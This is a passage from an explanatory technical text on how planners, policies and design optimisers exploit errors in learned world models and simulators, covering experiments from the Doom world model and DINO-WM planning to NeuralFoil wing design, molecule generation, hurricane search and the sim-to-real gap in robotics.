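These guarantees are hard to apply to the world models described so far. The error δ is the maximum over all states and actions, so one bad state can make it large. A model that is certain a box will fall, when the box will stay on the desk, has δ = 1 even if it is perfect everywhere else. For ε = 1, the safe horizon is then 2, which is much too pessimistic for a robot that never goes near the desk. The measure also ignores how far apart two outcomes are, so a model that confidently predicts a ball's position one millimetre off counts as just as wrong as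 one that is off by several metres. The theorems cover only finite sets of states, and the paper leaves continuous state spaces to future work.

The formula guarantees safety within the safe horizon but doesn't predict failure beyond it, so a planner that looks further ahead may still work well. The general advice is consistent with *POMRL*, which finds that the best planning horizon is shorter when data are scarce.

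### When acting on a model changes the world

So far we have assumed that the world stays the same while the planner searches for plans. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that acting on a model can change the relationships it captured. At the time, many statistical models of the economy implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had tended to move in opposite directions. But that pattern depended on the decisions of firms and workers, which in turn depended on what they expected the government to do. If the government kept inflation high, people would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the pattern could disappear.

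According to this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, a model could fit every historical observation and still mislead a government that used it to choose a new policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites the critique as an example from outside machine learning of optimising against an imperfect model. The mechanism differs from that of the optimizer's curse, which can occur when a planner picks one of many plans, even if the world never reacts to the choice. The Lucas critique can apply even when the government considers only one policy.

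The Rocket League model from earlier could run into the same problem. It learned from bots that nearly always rush the ball at kickoff, so a policy trained inside it might learn to wait and take advantage of the rush. Human opponents could notice this and hold back too. An insider who knew that opponents adapt could predict that the policy's advantage would shrink. The critique hardly matters for the weather models, because forecasts don't change the weather. It also matters much less if a model represents how other people will respond.

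### How competence limits error

An agent that succeeds at many long tasks in the real world can't be wrong about everything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as $n$ sub-goals in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between such sequences. On each goal, its chance of success is at least $1-f$ times that of the best possible agent, where $f$ is the failure rate. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can then work out the probability $P$ of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

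$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}$$

The method offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose someone tells the robot to kick the ball against the stone 100 times, and lets it decide beforehand whether to aim for at most 40 bounces to the left or for more than 40. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. Repeating the offer with other cut-offs shows where its choice switches, which gives a rough estimate of how often the ball goes left.

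For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of up to 101 steps, the error for an event with a probability of one half is at most 7.5 percentage points. With goals of 10,001 steps, it is at most 0.75 points. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no world model, and Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

They tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the theorem would suggest. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* later weakened the requirements, so the agent only needs to handle goals with two alternatives.

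The theorem is compatible with the claim that imperfect models are exploitable, because it allows small errors, and small errors are enough for a reversed pair to exist. It does rule out an agent that performs well on a wide range of long tasks while its choices reflect a badly wrong picture of common events. This holds only if the agent performs well in the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent does well only by the standards of its own world model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes.

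The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If an event has a 1% probability, the agent with 101-step goals could be off by as much as 1.5 percentage points, so its choices might be consistent with the event never happening or with it happening 2.5% of the time. A robot could fetch balls reliably for months with a poor estimate of how often a loose fence panel gives way. Whether the poor estimate matters depends on how often the robot's planner proposes going through the fence.

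## Experiments on planners and design tools that optimise against a learned model

The gap in the garden robot's fence is invented, but something similar happened in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned model of a Doom level. In that level, monsters across the room throw fireballs, and a run lasts at most 2,100 time steps. In early experiments, a policy trained inside the model found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some runs. If a fireball began to form anyway, the policy could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in the real game.

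Ha and Schmidhuber explain that their model only approximates the game and couldn't keep track of how many monsters there were. The policy also received the model's internal memory as input, which made it easier to find movements that pushed this memory into states where fireballs disappear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a policy trained this way as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

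Their remedy was to add randomness. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to several possible next states. A setting called the temperature, τ, adjusts these probabilities by raising each to the power 1/τ and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the model gives a fireball a 10% chance, a temperature of 1.15 raises that to about 13%, while a temperature of 0.1 lowers it to less than one in a billion.

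| Temperature | Average survival in the model (steps) | Average survival in the real game (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.1, shown in the top row, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the policy does, so almost any policy gets a nearly perfect score. The search has nothing to learn from, and the resulting policy does about as well in the real game as random play, which averages 210 steps. This row therefore probably doesn't show exploitation, even though it looks like the worst case. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation, because there the policy scored well in the model through particular movements that don't work in the real game.

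Randomness makes such tricks less reliable, since a fireball may appear even when the agent moves the right way. At a temperature of 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, so the policy survived longer in the real game than in the model. Higher temperatures made the model too hard to learn from. Finding the best temperature requires testing the policies in the real game, where survival at 1.15 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 556 steps.

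### Planning for longer and failing more often

The Doom model is eight years old, and the network that predicted its next state had only 1.7 million parameters. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often planners exploit three recent world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. The title compares planning to a known way of fooling image classifiers. An optimiser can adjust a mosaic of coloured blocks until a classifier labels it a tabby cat with 99% confidence. A planner similarly adjusts a sequence of actions until the model predicts that they reach the goal.

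In the main tests, each plan had 25 actions, and the world model predicted one latent state for every five actions. The planner used the cross-entropy method, keeping 30 of 300 plans in each round, and after 30 rounds it returned the average of its final distribution. After each round, Tian and colleagues took the search's current plan and executed it in the simulator from the original starting point. Most earlier tests reported only whether the agent eventually succeeded, often after several rounds of replanning.

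On a task called Wall, an agent has to get through a door into another room. Its plans succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The plans' predicted results kept improving throughout the search, but their actual results began to worsen after round 11.

The number of plans compared predicts the damage poorly. When Tian and colleagues drew 900 plans per round, final success on Wall was 45%, slightly higher than with 300. Doubling the number of rounds did much more harm, even though it involved fewer plans in total.

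To compare planners, they measured what they call the adversarial rate, the share of problems that a planner solved after some round but failed with its final plan. Besides the cross-entropy method (CEM), they tested model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the candidate plans and gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost.

| Task | World model | Planner | Problems solved after some round | Share then lost |
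|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 111 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 122 | 52% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | LeWM | CEM | 137 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 110 | 32% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | LeWM | MPPI | 151 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 152 | 16% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 104 | 14% |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | LeWM | CEM | 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom (going through a door) | LeWM | CEM | 165 | 7% |
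| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 185 | 7% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 48 | 6% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze (steering a point through a maze) | DINO-WM | CEM | 50 | 0% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that seven of the 13 combinations need repair and that the other six are sound. The two groups aren't sharply separated, since the seventh lost 14% and the eighth lost 8%. The measure may also count some bad luck as exploitation, because small changes between rounds can turn a success into a failure when a plan ends near the distance threshold for success. The very low rates on some tasks suggest that this effect is usually small.

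The seven combinations also all come from three tasks, Wall, Cube and Reacher, while the other six all come from different tasks. DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method lost 52% of its solved problems on Wall but none on PushT or PointMaze. So knowing the world model and the planner isn't enough to predict whether exploitation will occur.

Tian and colleagues also executed 50 candidate plans from the same round on Wall, to compare the differences in their predicted costs with the differences in their true costs. On average, 85% of a predicted difference carried over to the true costs at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. The share probably fell because the search narrows, so the remaining plans differ less in how well they work and the model's errors account for more of the difference in their predicted costs. But 44% should still favour the better plans, so the average doesn't fully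 explain why success fell. It may include problems on which the model ranked the plans in the wrong order.

### The faulty labels behind the Wall failures

Tian and colleagues traced most of the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. One unit of action moves the agent two units in the recorded frames but only one in the positions stored alongside them. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it underestimated the change in the agent's position by half. In the failed plans, the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because those data contained the same mistake.

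Fine-tuning DINO-WM on corrected positions raised final success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. On a set of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached 84% success with corrected labels and only 42% with the original ones, so extra training doesn't explain the improvement. An insider who had noticed the mismatch could have predicted that plans would specify too much movement. But the study's most dramatic result comes largely from one faulty dataset, and the study doesn't identify a similar cause for the failures on Cube or Reacher.

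Some of the failed plans used actions larger than any in the training data. Forbidding such actions cut the adversarial rate on Wall to 37% and raised success to 52%. On Cube, where only 3% of the planned actions were out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. The adversarial plans there combined in-range actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

Another option is to check the model's prediction for signs that a plan will fail. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores by measuring how often a failed plan was scored as more suspicious than a successful one, where 50% is chance. The predicted cost achieved 51% on Wall and 55% on Cube. Scores based on how unfamiliar the predicted states are reached at most 56% on Wall and 63% on Cube. The model usually predicts that a failed plan will end in an ordinary scene at the goal, because the planner searched for plans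 with that predicted outcome.

### The round-trip check

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose comparing a plan's actions with the states that the model predicts for them. They train a small network on the original recordings to infer what the agent did between two successive states. The planner applies this network to the predicted states and penalises a plan if the inferred actions don't match the planned ones. They call this a round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

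Suppose a plan tells the garden robot to make five moves totalling ten metres, but the predicted states look like the result of moves totalling five metres. This mismatch is a reason to distrust the prediction, even if the predicted sequence ends with the robot beside the ball.

The network infers only the sum of each block of five actions, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same place. Going forward three metres and back one ends in the same spot as going forward two. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in these sums, while a network built to infer the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

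If $r$ is the average squared mismatch and $\hat{c}$ is the predicted cost, the planner minimises

$$\hat{c} + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat{c})}{\sigma(r)}\,r$$

where each σ is the spread of that quantity over the current round's candidates. The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, and β sets how much the mismatch matters.

With the check, final success on Wall rose from 39% to 76% without any correction to the labels, and the adversarial rate fell to 10%. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79%. Stopping the search at the best possible round would have given only 56% on Wall and 68% on Cube. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, where actions are forces on joints and so don't simply add up, success rose only from 37% to 41%.

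The check did not significantly improve success rates on the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and some fell. JEPA-WM's success rate dropped from 67% to 52% on PushT, and DINO-WM's from 100% to 92% on PointMaze. It therefore makes sense to measure the adversarial rate before using the check, and Tian and colleagues suggest doing so on about 50 problems.

### Wings designed with a learned flow model

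Engineers who design with a learned simulator face a similar risk, except that they search over shapes instead of actions. *NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025), which describes a learned simulator of air flowing past a wing, calls design optimisation an adversarial process because an optimiser exploits errors in the model along with the physics.

NeuralFoil predicts the lift and drag of an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. It learned from XFoil, a standard physics program. Sharpe and Hansman blended and distorted shapes from a library of 2,174 airfoils to create 7.9 million cases, and XFoil found a solution for 56% of them. They also used the failures to train NeuralFoil to estimate whether XFoil would find a solution. This estimate, reduced for inputs far from the training data, is NeuralFoil's "confidence" in its prediction.

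To see whether an optimiser would exploit NeuralFoil, they chose a problem with a known good answer, the wing of a human-powered aircraft called Daedalus. The optimiser had to minimise average drag across six amounts of lift while keeping the wing thick enough for its supports. They list no limit on confidence for this problem. In XFoil, the result performed about as well as an airfoil optimised directly with XFoil and the one an expert had designed for the aircraft.

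The same simulator did less well in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used it to optimise a small glider's wing together with the way it flies. One task was to land in as short a distance as possible. The researchers normally required a confidence of at least 0.6 in all the conditions the glider would meet in flight, and then tried removing this limit.

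Without the limit, the landing's predicted score (lower is better) fell by 17%, from 192 to 160, but confidence dropped almost to zero. The wing's upper surface crossed its lower one, so nobody could build it. XFoil found no solution for 92% of the conditions near the flight path, and for the rest NeuralFoil had a median error of 13%. With the limit, confidence was 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%.

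The test covers one task and can't show how much worse the impossible wing would have performed, because XFoil mostly failed on it. Still, optimising against NeuralFoil with the limit in place produced gains as measured by XFoil. On another task, Affinita and colleagues started from three standard airfoils and increased the average gliding distance from 24 to 60 metres, with XFoil evaluating the final designs.

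The same simulator probably worked for one task and failed for the other because the tasks favour different wing shapes, though nobody has tested this directly. A low-drag wing looks much like the wings engineers already build, which were the basis of the training data. A glider that must stop quickly benefits from a thick wing that acts as an air brake, so optimising for that task favours unusual shapes.

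*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) tested several optimisers on a wider range of shapes. NeuralFoil's predictions for the best designs were within 2.67% of XFoil's when the aim was to reduce an airfoil's drag across several flight conditions. The gap was larger when the optimisers maximised the lift-to-drag ratio in a single condition, at about 9% for the best design and up to 18% for others that the search had tried.

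By comparison, NeuralFoil's average drag error on its own varied test set is 2.0%. Fazliani and colleagues suggest that dividing lift by drag amplifies errors, and that predictions are least reliable at the edge of the range where confidence is high. If the optimiser favours designs that the model overrates, that would also make the gap larger for the chosen design than on average. The optimiser may be less able to exploit a mistake when a design has to do well in several conditions, because the mistake would have to help in most of them.

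The optimisers in ShapeBench also produced cars with oddly drooping rear ends, for which another learned simulator predicted very low drag. Automatic checks flagged these designs as probable exploitation. Nobody could confirm this or measure the error with a flow simulation, because the original simulations required a restricted software licence.

### Molecules with high predicted scores

Chemists often have to make a new molecule before they can check it. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*, Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues (2025) searched for molecules that block EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. Three learned models predicted how strongly each molecule would block the protein, how well it would survive in the body and how easily it would pass through cell membranes.

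In one search, the generator tried to raise all three predictions. In another, a molecule scored zero unless it was similar enough to the training data of all three models. The study measured similarity by listing the small structural features in two molecules and dividing the number they share by the number found in at least one of them. If two molecules have 50 features each and share 40, their similarity is 40/60, or 0.67. The required similarity to the closest training molecule was 0.66 for the model predicting EGFR blocking, 0.55 for the one predicting survival in the body and 0.43 for the one predicting passage through membranes.

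Both searches produced high predictions. The unrestricted search moved far from the training data, and its molecules looked nothing like known EGFR blockers. The model predicted that some molecules from the restricted search would halve the protein's activity at concentrations below 10 nanomoles per litre, and these molecules contained a ring structure typical of known blockers. The restricted search also produced an already approved drug, so at least one of its high predictions was presumably right.

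Yoshizawa and colleagues describe the unrestricted result as reward hacking. Their evidence is that the molecules are unfamiliar, which makes the predictions unreliable but not necessarily wrong. Requiring molecules to resemble familiar ones would also rule out a good drug of an entirely new kind. In the Wall experiment, by contrast, the evidence is direct because the plans failed when executed.

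Chemists who know what a score rewards can sometimes predict how a search will exploit it. Docking programs, for example, score how well a molecule fits a protein, partly by rewarding contacts between the two. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes how a molecule generator can raise this score by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, even though these chains make the molecule harder to produce and less able to cross membranes.

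*Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* argues that the risk is larger when a score guides the generator than when chemists use it only to rank finished molecules. Ranking a fixed list still selects for overrated molecules, but a generator can keep making new molecules of the kinds that score too high.

### A storm that may or may not be possible

Predictions about a hurricane that has never occurred are even harder to check. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model to search for such storms, which could help planners prepare for them. They started from the weather on 22 September 2022, when Hurricane Fiona was heading north over the Atlantic. They then looked for small changes to that weather that would make Fiona turn west within two days and hit the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

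The model was NeuralGCM, which combines equations for atmospheric motion with learned corrections. The search followed the model's gradients for 1,000 steps to reduce

$$(z-g)^2 + \alpha D + \beta N$$

Here $z$ is a measure of pressure at the point where Sandy came ashore, and $g$ is a target value for an extremely deep storm. $D$ measures how much the search has changed the starting temperatures, and $N$ measures how abruptly the pressure pattern changes in the first hour. Without the $N$ term, noise that the atmosphere would quickly smooth out built up in the starting weather, so the search evidently produces artefacts unless the objective penalises them.

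The search found a storm with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 in the real Hurricane Sandy. Hakim and Agrawal repeated the search with four other hurricanes and got storms with central pressures between 922 and 936 hectopascals.

There is some evidence that the Fiona storm could really happen. It grew by merging with a trough, a dip in the jet stream, as Sandy did. An artefact wouldn't necessarily follow a known physical process. The storm also formed in two versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids, at 927 and 929 hectopascals. Each version's corrections were trained separately, so an error specific to one network should not have appeared in the others. But all the versions learned from ERA5 and have a common design, so they could share errors.

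Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes of similar average size to the starting temperatures, and none produced a storm anything like it. They take this as a sign that the storm is unlikely. The result doesn't show whether the storm is possible, because random changes would be just as unlikely to trigger a narrow error in the model.

Comparing the ingredients with observations is more informative. In the simulated trough, the temperature halfway up the atmosphere fell to −22°C. Since the early 1960s, the lowest temperatures weather balloons have recorded at two stations in Virginia for the same date and hour are −21°C and −20°C, although one station recorded −23°C two days earlier in September. The simulated trough is therefore close to the limit of what people have observed.

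The storm itself is harder to judge. NeuralGCM's grid cells in the search were roughly 300 kilometres wide, far too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane, and the unaltered forecast made Fiona much weaker than it really was. So the model ordinarily makes storms too weak, while the search favours any error that makes a storm stronger. These results don't show which effect is larger.

The best test would be to start a detailed physics model from the altered weather and see whether the same storm forms. Hakim and Agrawal call for this test but haven't run it. If the storm formed in several models with different cloud equations and different learned parts, or no learned parts at all, it would be unlikely to be an artefact. If it formed only in NeuralGCM, it would much more likely be an artefact, like the vanishing fireballs.

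### When a search exploits its model

A low average error doesn't seem to protect a model from exploitation. When Tian and colleagues recalculated some internal settings of the LeWM model for TwoRoom, its error on held-out data fell from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%. DINO-WM's error on Wall also looked normal.

It matters more whether the search can reach a mistake that improves the predicted result. On Wall, large actions let the planner reach such a mistake, and correcting it removed most of the failures without changing the planner. With NeuralFoil, the landing task rewarded unusual shapes and the Daedalus task didn't. Limits on confidence or similarity keep a search away from unfamiliar designs, but they may not prevent errors in familiar cases, like those planners found on Cube with ordinary actions.

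Acting in the actual environment during the search also makes a difference. The Doom policy trained entirely inside the model, whereas the planner in the standard version of the Wall task stops after ten rounds and replans after the agent has carried out the plan. By the second plan, the agent had solved 88% of the problems, almost the same as the 89% it solved with the round-trip check. Replanning didn't remove the problem on Cube, where success was 70% without the check and 81% with it.

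Exploitation is therefore most likely when a long search can reach an error that makes bad options look good, and nothing outside the model corrects that error along the way. No single experiment has varied all these conditions, and most of the evidence comes from simulators or small tasks. Replanning also only helps if the agent survives its first mistake.

### Agents that make poor use of a perfect model

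A system can also fail because it hardly uses its world model or misinterprets its predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models simulate an action before taking it. The models, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, date from 2024 and 2025, so newer agents may do better.

The agents' tasks were two grid puzzles, navigation in a house and control of a robot arm. In these tasks, the "world model" was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions had no errors to exploit. The copy should have been especially useful in the puzzles, where one wrong move can drop the player into a hole or leave a box stuck against a wall.

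Yet average success fell for six of the nine agents when they had access to the copy, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of tasks, and its success rose from 47% to 48%. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all tasks, and its success fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring the agents to simulate every action before taking it made the results even worse. There were exceptions, such as the puzzle FrozenLake, where GPT-5's success rose from 77% to 89%.

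Agents that ran more simulations tended to do worse. Qian and colleagues found that some kept simulating and changing their plans without making progress, while others misread the results. They used GPT-4o to help sort the failures by cause, so the categories are rough. Agents may also run more simulations on harder problems, which would partly explain why those that ran more did worse.

They also tested the agents on questions about pictures, using a video model, Wan2.1, to simulate outcomes. Wan2.1 makes mistakes, but it had little effect on the answers, and GPT-5 never used it. The agents that did use it often had it illustrate a single guess, and a convincing video of a wrong guess could make them more confident in it. Errors in the world model may have mattered here, but the agents weren't searching many options for the best prediction.

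Replacing the Wan2.1 simulator with the stronger Wan2.2 changed accuracy by at most one percentage point in tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Training an agent to use the simulator also had a small effect. After the smallest Qwen model learned from 531 successful examples, it ran simulations more often, and its success rate on FrozenLake rose from 45% to 48%, but its accuracy on a set of picture questions unlike those in its training fell from 54% to 53%.

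## The gap between simulation and the real world

The agents in those grid puzzles had an exact copy of their environment, but nobody can build one for a robot in a kitchen. Engineers have long written robot simulators by hand, using equations for motion, contact and friction, and these simulators also leave things out. Mei and colleagues explain that physics engines simplify the laws of physics to save computing time, and that they are least realistic for cloth and other objects that bend.

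The reality gap is a policy's performance in simulation minus its performance in the real world. It is positive when the simulator overestimates performance and negative when it underestimates it. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real-world attempts. A simulator that predicts 60%, 40% and 20% underestimates each by 20 points but still ranks them correctly. One that predicts 70%, 75% and 45% has a smaller average error but ranks the second policy first. A constant error matters when deciding whether a robot is good enough to use. A ranking error is worse when choosing between policies, because subtracting the average error from every prediction doesn't change the ranking.

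### Too little noise, or too much

An early experiment tested whether adding noise to a simulator narrows the gap. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, measured the sensors and motors of a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under six centimetres wide, and fitted a simulator to the measurements. They then evolved small neural networks in the simulator to avoid obstacles or to find a lamp. Depending on the run, the simulated sensors and motors had no noise, as much noise as the real ones, or twice as much. They ran the evolution five times for each task at each noise level, loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot, and scored out of ten how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

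| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, finding the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Same as the real robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These are subjective scores for a few controllers, but those evolved with too little noise generally moved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation, and those evolved with too much generally moved less erratically. Someone who had measured the noise could have predicted the direction of the difference.

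Evolution also produced controllers that relied on both mistakes. Without noise, one controller scored well in simulation by always turning exactly ninety degrees, which kept it circling the room. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it left this route and hit obstacles on the side where its network was blind. With double noise, another controller needed the noise in its light sensors to drive forward. When it faced the lamp, both sensor readings fell just short of the required threshold, and the simulated noise regularly pushed them over it. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the wall. A simulator noisier than reality can therefore still overrate some policies.

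### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured the effect of one flaw in the simulator Habitat. They scanned a room with cardboard obstacles, imported the scan into Habitat, and tested nine navigation policies in 405 runs in the real room and 405 in the simulated copy. The real runs took about 40 hours.

In the Habitat simulator, an agent that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Policies trained in the simulator learned to cut corners by sliding. Habitat measured each slide as a straight line, even if that line went through the wall, so it recorded some routes as shorter than the shortest possible route.

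The researchers scored each policy on its success rate and efficiency, which is 1 for reaching the goal by the shortest route and 0 for failing. They then turned sliding off. The last row of the table shows the average of the efficiency scores they published for the nine policies.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of simulated and real success | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of simulated and real efficiency | 0.60 | 0.88 |
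| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average reality gap in efficiency | +0.10 | −0.05 |

Turning off one setting, sliding, reversed the sign of the average gap and corrected much of the ranking. With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, so simulated success rates could hardly distinguish policies whose real success rates varied widely.

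When the simulator allowed sliding along walls, the three policies trained with sliding had an average gap of +0.16, compared with +0.08 for the six trained without it. Sliding seems to inflate any policy's simulated performance, especially if the policy learned to rely on it. But the comparison is rough because the two groups also trained with different amounts of noise.

The correlations after the fix may be slightly too high, a version of the optimizer's curse. Kadian and colleagues tested eleven levels of motor noise, each with sliding on and off, and kept the setting with the highest correlation for these nine policies. That setting had no motor noise. They take this as a sign that their noise model was unrealistic, so their finding doesn't contradict the Khepera results. Later navigation work, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*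 (2020), also turned sliding off.

### Training in many simulators at once

A gap can also arise when nobody has made an identifiable mistake and the simulator's settings are merely uncertain. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case. Suppose an engineer draws $n$ simulators at random from a range of plausible settings and trains a policy to do well in them. Let $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ be policy $\pi$'s average return in those $n$ simulators, and $J(\pi)$ its average over the whole range. The simulation optimisation bias is

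$$b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi \hat{J}_n(\pi)\big] - \max_\pi J(\pi) \ge 0$$

It can't be negative, for the same reason that the best of several unbiased predictions tends to be too high.

The garden robot's lawn is equally likely to be dry or wet. A fast policy earns a return of 10 on dry grass and 0 on wet, for an average of 5. A slow policy earns 6 on both. Suppose the engineer trains in a single simulator whose grass is also equally likely to be dry or wet. If it is dry, the fast policy wins with a predicted return of 10, and if it is wet, the slow policy wins with 6. The winner's predicted return therefore averages 8, but no policy can average more than 6 across lawns, so the prediction has an upward bias of 2. Averaging returns over two simulators reduces the bias to 1, and averaging over three reduces it to 0.75.

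Training in many simulators is called domain randomisation, and it works as follows:

1. List the physical quantities that the simulator may have wrong, such as masses, friction and delays.
2. Choose a plausible range for each.
3. Draw random combinations of values, each of which defines one simulator.
4. Train a single policy to earn the highest average return across all of them.
5. Run this policy on the real robot without further training.

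Muratore and colleagues add a test before the last step. They train rival policies, each on a new set of simulators, and measure how much better each rival does than the candidate on that set. If the candidate's estimated shortfall is too large, they start again with more simulators.

They tested this on two real devices, which balance a ball on a plate and a pole on a cart. A policy trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real devices it failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and in all ten with the pole. Policies trained with randomisation mostly worked on the real devices.

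Training over a range of conditions lowers performance under the conditions that actually hold. On a lawn known to be dry, the slow policy earns 6, while the fast one would earn 10. In simulated tests by Muratore and colleagues, a related method that concentrates on the hardest settings did worse under ordinary conditions and better under difficult ones, such as low friction. Wider ranges protect against more mistakes but lower performance further. Training also takes more computing time.

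Randomisation protects only against errors in the parameters that someone chose to vary. The gap was larger in the pole experiment than in the ball experiment, which Muratore and colleagues attribute to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. Their guarantee assumes that the real world is another draw from the chosen range. If every simulated lawn is wetter than the real one, a policy's simulated return may be lower than its real return, even if the engineer picked that policy because its simulated return was the highest.

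One response is to choose the ranges using real trials. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) does this with two nested searches. The inner search trains a policy in the current range of simulators, and the outer search adjusts the range to raise the policy's return on the real robot.

### Learned simulators that have seen few failures

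Robotics groups increasingly test policies in video models. The policies in the experiments below mostly learned from recorded demonstrations, not inside the video model used to test them. They had no opportunity to learn to exploit the model's errors, so if it overestimates their performance, there must be another cause.

The video model's training data is a likely source of this error. People record robots mostly to show them how to do a task, so most clips end in success. Suppose 98 of every 100 clips in which a gripper closes around a carton end with the carton in the air. A model that always predicts a lift, even when the grip is slightly crooked, will be right 98% of the time on such clips. If engineers use it to test a policy that misses half its grasps, it will show nearly all of those misses as lifts and greatly overestimate the policy's success rate.

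In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the video model Wan2.2 showed a robot cleanly lifting a milk carton even though the instruction said the robot fails to lift it. The paper attributes this to a "success prior" learned from mostly successful clips. More generally, *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) found that models trained on expert demonstrations follow demonstrated actions better than other valid actions.

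The optimism should be largest for weak policies, because they fail more often. *DreamTrue* (2026) tested this with four policies on three two-armed tasks, comparing each video model's predictions with a physics simulation. For a baseline video model, the best-fitting line was

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.087 + 0.919 \times \text{true success}$$

A policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed 8.7% of the time, while a perfect policy would get almost exactly the right score. After extra training on the outcomes of alternative actions, the typical error in a success rate fell from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, and the average bias almost disappeared.

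In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well five video models predict motion. They shifted, rotated or mistimed successful simulated grasps, producing about 62,000 recordings in which objects are lifted, pushed, tilted or dropped. They had the models predict the results of such actions and tracked points on the object and the gripper over 16 frames. As a baseline, they also scored a prediction that repeats the first frame.

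| Prediction | Error for the object (pixels) | Error for the gripper (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| First frame repeated | 9.38 | 9.47 |
| LingBot-VA | 9.60 | 9.63 |
| DreamDojo | 9.57 | 9.54 |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 9.07 | 5.87 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 8.63 | 6.32 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 8.40 | 7.42 |

LingBot-VA and DreamDojo got the gripper's movement wrong, so we can learn little from their results about failed grasps in particular. Cosmos3 Nano is more informative because it cut the gripper's error by 38% but the object's by only 3%. Its predictions of the robot's movement were fairly good, but those of the robot's effect on the object were very poor.

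Zhao and colleagues also compared 100 pairs of recordings that start from the same image but continue with different actions. When Cosmos3 Nano predicted how the two outcomes would differ, its error was 21% larger than if it had predicted no difference. Video models made a similar mistake when the only difference was a box's overhang rather than the robot's actions.

Part of the problem is that the training data lacks examples of failure. A model trained only on clips of a gripper successfully holding an object had an error of 12.8 pixels on cases where the gripper closed without securing it. When such failures made up half the training clips, the same model's error on them fell to 10.5 pixels, while its error on successful holding rose slightly, from 7.1 to 7.3.

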